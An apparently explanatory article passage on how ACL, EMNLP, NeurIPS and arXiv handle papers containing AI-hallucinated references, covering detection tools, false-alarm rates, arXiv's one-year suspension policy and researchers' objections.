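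During its final checks in 2026, ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, found nonexistent works in the references of more than 100 papers it had already accepted, according to Badalova and Mayr. ACL announced that it would reject papers with hallucinated references, arguing that a fabricated citation compromises the whole document. It later updated the statement to require that the affected papers go through the normal resubmission process.

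EMNLP has chosen GPTZero, a commercial checker. The company has announced that its software will check every reference in every submission, and that senior committee members will then verify the flagged ones. The conference may reject a paper with any "unverifiable" reference and bar all its authors from submitting in 2026 and 2027. "Unverifiable" is broader than "invented", since a real but obscure work can also be hard to verify. If GPTZero still flags 47% of real references, the committee will have to clear about 19 false alarms for a typical paper with 40 references.

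NeurIPS has been less definite. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) interprets the NeurIPS board's response to the 53 papers as a sign that the board was undecided. The post asks whether a conference should retract such papers or let their authors correct them, and what one invented reference reveals about the rest of a paper.

arXiv's answer is a ban. On May 14, 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the penalty for authors who leave "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. Hallucinated references count, as do leftover chatbot instructions. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that a first offence brings a one-year suspension. After that, arXiv will accept the authors' work only if a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted it first. A moderator has to flag the violation and a section chair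 has to confirm it, and authors can appeal.

A failed search alone shouldn't meet Dietterich's standard, because the tools often miss real papers. A DOI that leads to an unrelated article, combined with a title missing from several indexes, comes much closer to meeting it.

Dietterich argues that such evidence "means we can't trust anything in the paper", as quoted in Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They’re Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026). Zhao and colleagues' data give this some support. The rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, usually without auditing the references, as in those they accepted. But this is an average, so it doesn't show that a particular paper with one invented reference has other faults.

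Luca Ambrogioni, an AI researcher at the Donders Institute, called the rule far too strict for a single careless mistake. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, asked what happens when one author can't read the language of a work that a co-author cited. That author can usually still check that the work exists, and needs the co-author only to confirm that it supports the claim.
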